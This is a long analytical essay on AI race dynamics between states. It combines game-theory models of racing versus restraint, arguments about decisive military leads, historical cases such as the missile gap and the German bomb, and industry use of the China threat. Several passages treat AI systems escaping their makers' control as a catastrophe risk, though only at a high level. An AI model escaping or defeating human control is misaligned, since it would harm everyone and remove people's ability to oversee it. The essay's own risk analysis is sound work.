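If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a side that accelerates alone gains x(A − B) = 0.25 × 8 = 2. When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3. When c is 3, it is a stag hunt, with R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

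If its rival races, a country gains the same 2 by keeping up, since its chance of being first rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and it bears c either way. A larger c only means that the country should be more certain the rival will race before racing itself. With these numbers, it should race if it thinks the chance that the rival will race is above one third when c is 3, or above 90% when c is 20. This threshold approaches 100% as c grows but never reaches it.

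The condition also implies that a large prize isn't enough to justify a race. If x were 0.49, a country that accelerated alone would gain only 0.08, and any shared loss above that would remove the temptation. Neglecting precautions might bring a country little advantage because, as Abraham and colleagues mention, small accidents caused by haste could turn the public against the technology and stall the project.

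### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one country has a lead. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that "pauses" takes full precautions but can still finish first, and it has no such risk if it does. When the winner takes all, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and the harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of a win. The model also includes a number for technological uncertainty. The lower it is, the more a small advantage in capability or speed affects who wins.

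When uncertainty is 0.1 and the countries are equal, a country that races beats one that pauses 82% of the time. If its rival pauses, racing raises a country's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5%, and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Racing then leaves the country worse off if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a win is good (the 19.5-point gain divided by the 12.3-point added risk).

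If the rival is racing, racing too raises the country's chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points. It raises the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, because the rival was already creating most of the danger. Pausing is now better only if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a win is good.

A lead changes both figures. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both sides make the same choice, and 62% of the time if it pauses while the other side races.

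| Cost of catastrophe, in wins, above which a country pauses | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | always pauses | 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For equal countries, Roussel and colleagues call the outcome Preemption when the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. With the gap between leader and laggard, harm between 1.35 and 3.6 produces Subversion, in which only the laggard races. Above 3.6 the laggard pauses too, since it can count on the leader to pause. A country that boasts of its lead therefore has a weak claim that it must race, because it can pause at levels of harm that would leave an equal competitor, or a laggard, racing.

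These figures are sensitive to the settings. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds for equal countries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. The researchers chose the 15% figure using surveys as a guide. The model also uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so it can't represent a reckless shortcut that saves hardly any time. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is small now but growing as more people come to fear a loss of control.

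### When the rival is certain to race

In all three models, as the danger grows, a country loses its incentive to race against a rival that holds back long before restraint becomes its best response to a rival that is certain to race. With the numbers above, the first change happens at a 10% chance of doom in the blog post's model and at a shared loss of 2 in RAND's. The second change doesn't happen in either model unless doom is certain. In the model with equal countries, the two changes happen at 1.6 and 8.9.

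A country deciding whether to hold back should count only the danger that holding back would remove. If the rival also holds back, that is all of the danger, because the country's own project is the only source of it, but if the rival races, most or all of the danger remains whatever the country does.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that countries may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it. The paper assumes a race already under way, in which a country that doesn't deploy AGI can expect its rival to. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, that deploying it reduces a country's payoff by 10, that the chance of keeping control is one half, and that each side loses 1,000 if control fails. A country that deploys first gets −460 on average (50 − 500 − 10). A country that waits gets −500, because the rival's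 AGI is just as likely to escape. Deploying is better by 40, and the gap would be the same if each side stood to lose a million. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to wait.

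The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the case in which the rival races. If neither country deployed, each would get 0, which is far better than −460. The comparison leaves out this payoff, R, as Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway did. Tan acknowledges that his model begins after the countries in RAND's model have chosen whether to race.

The case for racing also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the blog post's model only the winner's AI can cause doom, and in RAND's the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A different model could give each racing country's AI its own independent chance q of escaping. In that model, if the rival's AI stays under control, joining the race gains a country W on average and adds q|D| of expected harm. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better choice once q passes one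 ninth, or about 11%, even against a rival certain to race. That threshold is barely above the 10% at which racing stops being worthwhile for a country that races alone.

If a two-sided race makes everyone more careless, the race can become a game of chicken. Suppose the chance of doom is 5% with one racer and 16% with two. Racing alone still beats joint restraint, with a payoff of 0.5 rather than 0. But a country whose rival is racing gets −1.40 if it holds back and −1.44 if it joins in. Abraham and colleagues list extra danger from a second racer among the changes that would alter their game. The blog post's author accepts in a comment that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, holding back might be best whatever the rival did.

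Whether a second racer adds to the danger depends on where the danger comes from. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If that had been physically possible, any country's bomb of the same kind could have done it, and holding back would have protected nobody from a rival that was certain to test one. Some of the danger from AI may be like this, if every developer relies on the same method of control and the method doesn't work. But each additional project also adds danger through its own mistakes, such as a rushed test or a badly specified goal. Both kinds of failure seem plausible, so assuming that a second racer adds no danger probably favours racing too much.

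### How the motive for racing creates the danger

The size of the danger is an input to the models. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race are already committed to believing the danger is large. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first and understand what is at stake. It derives three dangers from these assumptions.

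The first shared danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw one coming would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid that risk if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work at such a scale. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but in so close a race the United States would have no lead that let it slow down for safety. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some formal support to this worry. In its one-shot model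 of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

The second danger Katzke and Futerman describe is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so a decisive lead also requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.

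The third danger comes from winning the race. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, could dominate fellow citizens as easily as foreigners. A government that won a secret race to protect liberal democracy might therefore end it.

This is a good argument against anyone who describes superintelligence as all-powerful in a rival's hands and as an ordinary product in their own. It is less conclusive about the payoffs, because a decisive advantage makes winning more valuable as well as making a loss of control worse. If doom were only as bad as defeat, and defeat as bad as winning is good, the blog post's threshold would be 50% however powerful the technology was. The threshold is low only if doom is much worse than defeat. Otherwise, the chance of doom has to be high for racing to be a mistake, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how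 high it is. The threat to democracy lowers the value of winning even if the AI stays under control. But against a rival certain to race, that would make racing a mistake only if tyranny at home were at least as bad as domination from abroad.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt. Their description fits their example only if the rival's payoff is listed first in each pair. Read that way, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back (R), 2 if it races alone (T), 1 if both race (P) and 0 if only its rival races (S). A country with those payoffs should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will. They infer that an agreement could survive even if verification were far from perfect. That follows from these numbers, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the game. If R were closer to T, a country would need to be much more confident that its rival was holding back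 before it did the same.

In another example, a state that cares only about survival does build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

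The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear of igniting the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Someone who ranked the outcomes as he did would compare the chances of extinction. If China's AI were also 10% likely to escape, American restraint would leave a 2% chance of extinction instead of 10%, so that person would conclude that the United States should hold back. The two conclusions rest on the same forecasts and differ only in how much worse extinction is judged to be than defeat.

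Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that the fact that companies are racing doesn't show that going fast is good for them, even selfishly. Competitors can all misjudge a prize at the same time.

### Low estimates, large prizes and disagreement

Some people reply that the danger is too small to matter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people reason about AI risk, records several reasons for this view. Some speakers consider climate change, nuclear weapons or engineered diseases more credible threats than AI. Others say that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to AI doom, or that it may be centuries away.

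Few of these reasons help the case for racing. A loss of control can be less likely than nuclear war and still not be unlikely. Its probability isn't zero just because nobody can estimate it, and a government that races is acting as though it were small. If the danger is centuries away because powerful AI is centuries away, there is no urgent need to race to build it.

A country that puts the chance of doom at 1%, and thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Its expected payoff is 0.9 from racing alone and 0 from joint restraint. Nothing in the models counts against racing alone in that case, so the disagreement is about whether 1% is right. Many people close to the technology put the figure higher. Roussel and colleagues cite survey results from more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster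 on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. Amodei and Musk have also given figures of 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

A leader can accept those figures and still want to race, if winning is valuable enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people now alive, he finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He would reject the blog post's assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds, because everyone alive would still grow old and die. If superintelligence could add 1,000 years to the life of a person with 40 left, and only those years counted, the threshold would be 1,000/1,040, or 96%. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls this kind of acceleration abhorrent in present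 circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race threatens his chances of reaching 65.

Bostrom's argument supports building superintelligence, but that doesn't mean a country has to build it first. A cure for ageing would save American lives if China discovered it and shared it. The more of the benefit the loser receives, the less a country gains by racing when its rival is racing too. A government that cites longer lives as a reason to beat China would have to explain why China would keep the cure to itself.

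Officials may be moved less by the prize than by fear of defeat. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A leader who wants the prize may race even if the rival has stopped, while one who fears defeat may be willing to stop, but only with strong assurance that the rival has stopped too. In the example where losing carried a penalty of 5, a 30% suspicion that the rival was racing was enough to justify racing.

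Even that assurance may be impossible if the rival judges the danger differently. In the earlier case, where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that puts the chance of doom at 20% is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it trusted its rival. A rival that puts the chance at 5% gets 0.5 by racing alone and 0 from joint restraint, so it will race whatever the first country does. Knowing this, the first country does better by racing too, although it still believes the danger is 20%. RAND's model excludes this problem by giving both countries the same information and the same view of the risk, and Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among its limitations.

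Disagreement about who is more careful can do even more harm. If each country thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's, the shared danger no longer cancels out in Tan's comparison. Suppose ruin still has a payoff of −1,000, and a country puts its own chance of keeping control at 50% and its rival's at 40%. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −600, and deploying first is better by 140 instead of 40. If the payoff from ruin is −10,000, the advantage is 1,040. Tan calls the extra motive a "saviour premium" and names Amodei, Musk and Altman among those who have justified speed in this way. At most one of two countries can be right that it is the safer one, but if both reason like this, they will race harder the more they fear a catastrophe.

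## What it costs to come second

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, examines whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone built superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If losing the race means that, a country whose rival is racing gives up a great deal by holding back, and P is far above S. If losing means only the dependence that worries Britain, the difference between P and S may be too small to justify racing.

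RAND's model of two speeds makes this exact, with one addition: a cost k that only a racing country pays, such as the money it spends. With A and B again as the payoffs for coming first and second, and x as the slower country's chance of coming first,

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − k.

If x is 0.25, racing against a rival who is also racing is worthwhile only when A − B, the difference between first and second place, is more than four times k. People who call second place ruinous are claiming that A − B is enormous.

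### How a lead in AI could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case that coming second would be ruinous in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He starts by arguing that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can run huge numbers of copies day and night, and each generation of systems will help build a better one. Amodei says that AI systems have already begun helping to build their successors.

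If each advance speeds up the next, whoever starts sooner gains a growing lead. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers doing weapons research, and robot factories building their designs, so that a century of military progress takes less than a decade.

He then compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual speed, so a lead of two or three years would be about equal to the coalition's. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

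He adds that a lead of months might be enough. A tenfold speed-up doesn't support that, since three months would then equal only two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. For a lead of months to be enough, progress would have to be much faster than that, or the first superintelligent systems would have to be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone, which he considers possible.

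Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the outcome a strategic monopoly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that beyond a certain point the leader could keep its lead indefinitely, or widen it. In that case the loser could never catch up, as countries that fell behind usually have. But Hendrycks and colleagues advise against bidding for a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to one. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that nobody could assume one side would have a substantial lead.

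### Doubts about the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They suggest that people who want to race imagine a single step in ability that gives its owner power over everyone one step below. If progress is more continuous, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Staying far ahead is hard when each advance takes more resources than the last, because followers can learn from the leader's models and catch up with fewer resources.

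A country that is behind can also steal from the leader. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means keeping out the best-resourced governments, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could easily take the key algorithms or the finished model, and treats this as a reason to lock down American laboratories. Until those laboratories are secure, an American lead is worth much less than he says, because China could have a copy of whatever produced it.

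An intelligence explosion might put the leading country ahead faster than rivals could copy or steal its technology. But it would also make a loss of control more likely, as Katzke and Futerman argued. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no country would hold the advantage if control were lost. They don't regard any of these objections as conclusive, since AI might, for example, improve computer security enough to stop the theft.

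### Doubts about military dominance

Even a large lead can ruin a rival only if the leader turns it into military power. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that such a lead would not let a country conquer or freely coerce a nuclear-armed rival. To escape retaliation, the leader would need either to destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

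An attacker launching a first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried warhead at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could make it even harder by multiplying decoys, moving missile submarines into large inland lakes, or hiding small bombs inside the attacker's own territory, where no missile shield would help. North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's, already deters invasion this way.

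Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the side that is stronger. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war over, and that it could help China in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects delays between a brilliant design and a working weapon, because factories and armed forces have to reorganise first.

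*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but uncertainty helps the defender, because an attacker must be nearly certain of success and the defender needs only to leave some doubt. Even if an AI could disarm a nuclear power, its owner might not be convinced that it could, since the owner would lose several cities if the AI were wrong.

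A country with a secure nuclear arsenal seems able to survive coming second in AI, unless AI becomes very strange. A country without such an arsenal has more to fear. The United States and China, the countries that talk most about having to race, both have secure arsenals.

### Inventing first and using most

Officials also worry about economic decline. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that whether a country declines depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he says that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions were not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools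 and interchangeable parts, which American firms adopted widely because the country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.

AI seems to be this kind of technology. Ding's article for the China Leadership Monitor cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to have broad uses than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. If he is right, a country could slow work on its most advanced models for a year and lose little, provided its hospitals and factories kept adopting the models it already had.

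Ding himself thinks America is better placed than China to spread AI, and according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he advises America to concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Ding (2023) also said that his evidence concerned long-run growth and had less bearing on other ways in which AI might affect national security. That evidence can't rule out a disarming strike. And earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, whereas advanced AI might do much of that work itself.

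Military power, too, depends on more than having the best model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that AI-driven drones still need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. He asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long.

### China and Japan face steamships

Some countries that fell behind suffered badly. When Britain went to war with Qing China in 1839 over the opium trade, only the British had steam-powered warships. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer, could enter shallow rivers and move against the wind, and in January 1841 it helped destroy a squadron of war junks near Canton. Steamers later towed sailing warships up the Yangtze. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river, cutting a main grain route to Beijing. The next month the emperor's envoys signed a treaty that gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports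 and promised 21 million silver dollars.

Steamships were only part of the reason Britain won the war. Sailing ships carried most of the British guns, and China's artillery had fallen behind during a long peace. China was therefore behind in more than one type of ship. It had no industry that could build marine engines, so capturing a steamer would not have let it produce a fleet. Qing officials began building steamships in earnest only in the 1860s, after a second war in which British and French troops occupied Beijing.

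In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger squadron and got a treaty without a battle. Further treaties in 1858 exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and took away Japan's control over its tariffs. Japan did not fully recover that control until 1911.

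Japan's restraint with guns probably hurt it less in 1853 than its ban on building large ships, which dated from the 1630s. Japan had once made guns in large numbers, and Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) told how its rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century and its warriors went back to the sword. Other historians dispute the story. Regional lords kept their stocks of guns, farmers used them against wild boar, and demand fell largely because the country was at peace for more than two hundred years. Even with plenty of muskets, Japan would still have lacked steamships and heavy shell-firing guns in 1853.

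Japan recovered much better than China did. Its government lifted the ban on large ships within months of Perry's visit. That regime fell in 1868, but the country bought and built a modern navy, which destroyed most of a Russian fleet in 1905. Coming second ruined Japan's rulers but did much less harm to the country, so when a government says that "we" have no choice, the threat may be mainly to the government itself.

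### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a far more destructive advantage in 1945 and gained much less from it. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed.

Washington had no comparable success against Moscow. The Soviet Union refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but these could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift, not a threat, defeated the blockade. The American atomic monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack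 on western Europe, but this is hard to test without good evidence that Stalin planned one.

Truman never threatened to use the bomb to force Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017). But he later suggested in his memoirs that such a threat had driven them out.

Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs, about nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender, and that the Red Army could still advance into western Europe. Truman was also reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

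Perkovich was reviewing a book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who tested whether this experience was typical. They collected 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%.

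These figures count against the idea that a nuclear monopoly lets its owner dictate terms, but they don't show that nuclear weapons make threats weaker. The 20% represents only ten successes, and three of those are the same event, in which America, Britain and France all demanded that Serbian forces withdraw heavy guns from around Sarajevo. The figures also leave out demands that a weaker country never dared to make. Matthew Kroenig, whose study CNAS (2014) discusses alongside theirs, has argued that superiority does help when both sides have nuclear weapons.

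Why the threats failed matters more for AI than how often they failed. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that coercion works best when a state can credibly threaten to seize what it wants and can carry out the threat without suffering much for it. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they destroy territory without capturing it and provoke a reaction from everyone else. British steamships met both conditions, and so would the cheap robot armies that Aschenbrenner describes, at least against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

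### The supersonic airliner

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707, an American supersonic airliner, although Britain and France were already flying Concorde prototypes and the Soviet Union the Tu-144. The Federal Aviation Administration had forecast a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. President Nixon and other supporters warned that cancellation would cost tens of thousands of jobs and endanger America's leadership in aviation.

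The expected market for supersonic airliners never appeared. Airlines had taken options on more than seventy Concordes, but nearly all of those airlines withdrew. Only fourteen aircraft entered regular service, all with the British and French national carriers. The planes burned too much fuel, and their sonic booms kept them off most routes over land. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months, on one Soviet route, and no foreign airline bought it.

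Boeing meanwhile sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s, and American firms continued to build most of the world's airliners through the 1980s. Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time in 2003, but they were subsonic jets. Europe did get some benefit from Concorde, because some of its engineering helped Airbus. Still, the Americans were better off for having left the race. In the formula above, A − B was close to zero or even negative, while k would have been billions of dollars.

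Like many who have given similar warnings about AI, Nixon treated a lead in one prominent technology as a lead in everything that depended on it.

### Why falling behind cost some countries more

China was at least a generation behind Britain in 1840, whereas the Soviet Union was four years behind America. AI could make a short delay matter as much as a long one if automated research multiplies the speed of progress. At ten times the usual speed, a country six months behind would be missing five years of ordinary progress, which is closer to the Soviet position than to the Chinese one. For six months to equal the 20- or 30-year gap in the Gulf War, research would have to run 40 to 60 times as fast as usual.

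A lead lasts longer when it is harder for others to copy. China needed foundries, machine tools and engineers to build steamships. The Soviet Union needed spies as well as an immense industrial effort to build its bomb. But an AI model is a file, so a country with enough chips could run a stolen copy at once. If AI power comes to depend on robot factories and vast numbers of chips, copying will be slower and coming second will be a greater disadvantage.

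A temporary lead also does little harm unless the country holding it is able and willing to use it before it disappears. Britain could send steamers up the Yangtze while China had no way of striking London. America in the late 1940s had few atomic bombs, a president reluctant to use them, and allies within reach of the Red Army. The United States' estimate of S therefore depends on what China would be able and willing to do with a lead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says China would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", which is a claim about ability. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. Those leaders have the same problem in judging an American government that says it wants dominance.

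A decisive lead is still possible, and even a small chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Suppose a country that comes second usually loses 5 compared with coming first, but loses 100 if the winner's lead is decisive. If the chance of a decisive lead is 10%, the average loss is 14.5, and more than two thirds of it comes from that unlikely case. If x is 0.25 and k is 2, racing against a rival that is also racing is worthwhile once the chance of a decisive lead passes about 3%.

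The danger of AI itself can outweigh everything else in the same way. If a second racer adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, then k rises from 2 to 22. The chance of a decisive lead would then have to be above 87% to justify joining the race.

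## Whether the rival is really racing

Coming second is dangerous only if the rival is trying to come first. In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on p, the chance that its rival will race. People who say America has no choice tend to treat p as 100%. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. Many of the people who defended American strategy to him had first said they weren't experts on China.

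Governments have misjudged p before. The United States twice built up nuclear weapons partly because it overestimated what a rival was doing.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. HistoryNet lists other reasons for alarm. The Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, and they quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, used in one kind of reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, was working for them.

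According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They kept doing research but never turned it into a large industrial programme. Small teams trying to build a reactor competed for the same uranium and heavy water. Germany spent about $2 million on the work, compared with about $2 billion in the United States. In early 1945 the last German reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, failed to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

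British intelligence officers had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, didn't accept this. He later wrote that until the Allies had positive knowledge to the contrary, they had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. Preston (2017) attributes the scale of the Allied effort to uncertainty combined with fear of the worst case.

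Groves had also ordered the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, seizing papers and questioning physicists. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several nuclear scientists at the university. The scientists wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found many of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

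Starting the American project was probably still right. Holding back while Hitler acquired the only atomic bombs would have been a disaster, so S was very low, and a lower S lowers the threshold. In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2, the threshold is one third if S is 0, but only 5% if S is −17. Nobody in 1941 had good reason to put the chance of a German bomb below 5%.

Fear of Germany makes it harder to explain why the work continued after Strasbourg. Groves wanted more confirmation, and the mission kept hunting for Heisenberg until the spring. But by then American leaders had other reasons to want the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use it against Japan. Officials would have had trouble justifying the spending to Congress without a bomb to show for it, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left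 the project when he learned that Germany wasn't building a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

American leaders evidently preferred having the bomb alone to nobody having it, so T was above R. With those payoffs, learning that the rival isn't racing doesn't change the decision. The war with Japan makes this an unusual case, because the bomb seemed likely to shorten a war already under way. Still, a government that names a rival as its reason for racing may have acquired other reasons by the time the rival drops out.

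### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year later American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 10 ICBMs in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers to expect 1,000 Soviet missiles in 1961 against 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

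The agencies had estimated what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority, and they had little to check the figures against. U-2 spy planes had photographed only a fraction of the country, so finding no missile bases in the photographs didn't prove that none existed. The flights ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

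Reconnaissance satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, could cover far more ground. In June 1961 the agencies still thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. In September, with better photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviets actually had four launch pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two more at the test range in Kazakhstan. Their first ICBM was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch, so they had built few and were waiting for a better design. By then the United States had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines.

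Kennedy had sped up the American missile programmes that March, and he didn't reverse that decision when the estimate fell. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

### Why estimates lean upward

A planner whose mistakes could be fatal will sensibly prepare for the worst. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States had built more weapons than it needed because it had to allow for a Soviet build-up that was possible but never happened. But this caution should not affect the estimate of p, because the threshold already includes the harm of holding back against a racing rival, as P − S. An analyst who also raises p to be on the safe side counts that harm twice. If the threshold is one third, and the analyst believes p is 25% but reports 50%, the government will race when it should have held back.

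Secrecy makes an inflated estimate hard to correct. Rivals hide their programmes, so officials can mistake a lack of evidence for good concealment. A rival may also exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did, in the hope that others will back down.

Some people who make or publicise the estimates benefit when those estimates are frightening. During the missile gap debate, the Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

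Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces a similar pattern in AI. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over a scandal about Facebook users' data, warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in the same period.

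In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, arguing that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI action plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support proposals including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Companies have used the race to support opposite policies. Amodei has cited China when asking for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

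A speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false. If lobbyists would warn about China whether or not it was racing, their warnings aren't evidence about p, which is a reason to keep our estimate unchanged and look for other evidence. Sceptics have interests too. Nvidia, for example, would sell more chips if Washington worried less. A statement against the speaker's interest is more informative. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, yet the article criticises Anthropic's account of the race along with everyone else's.

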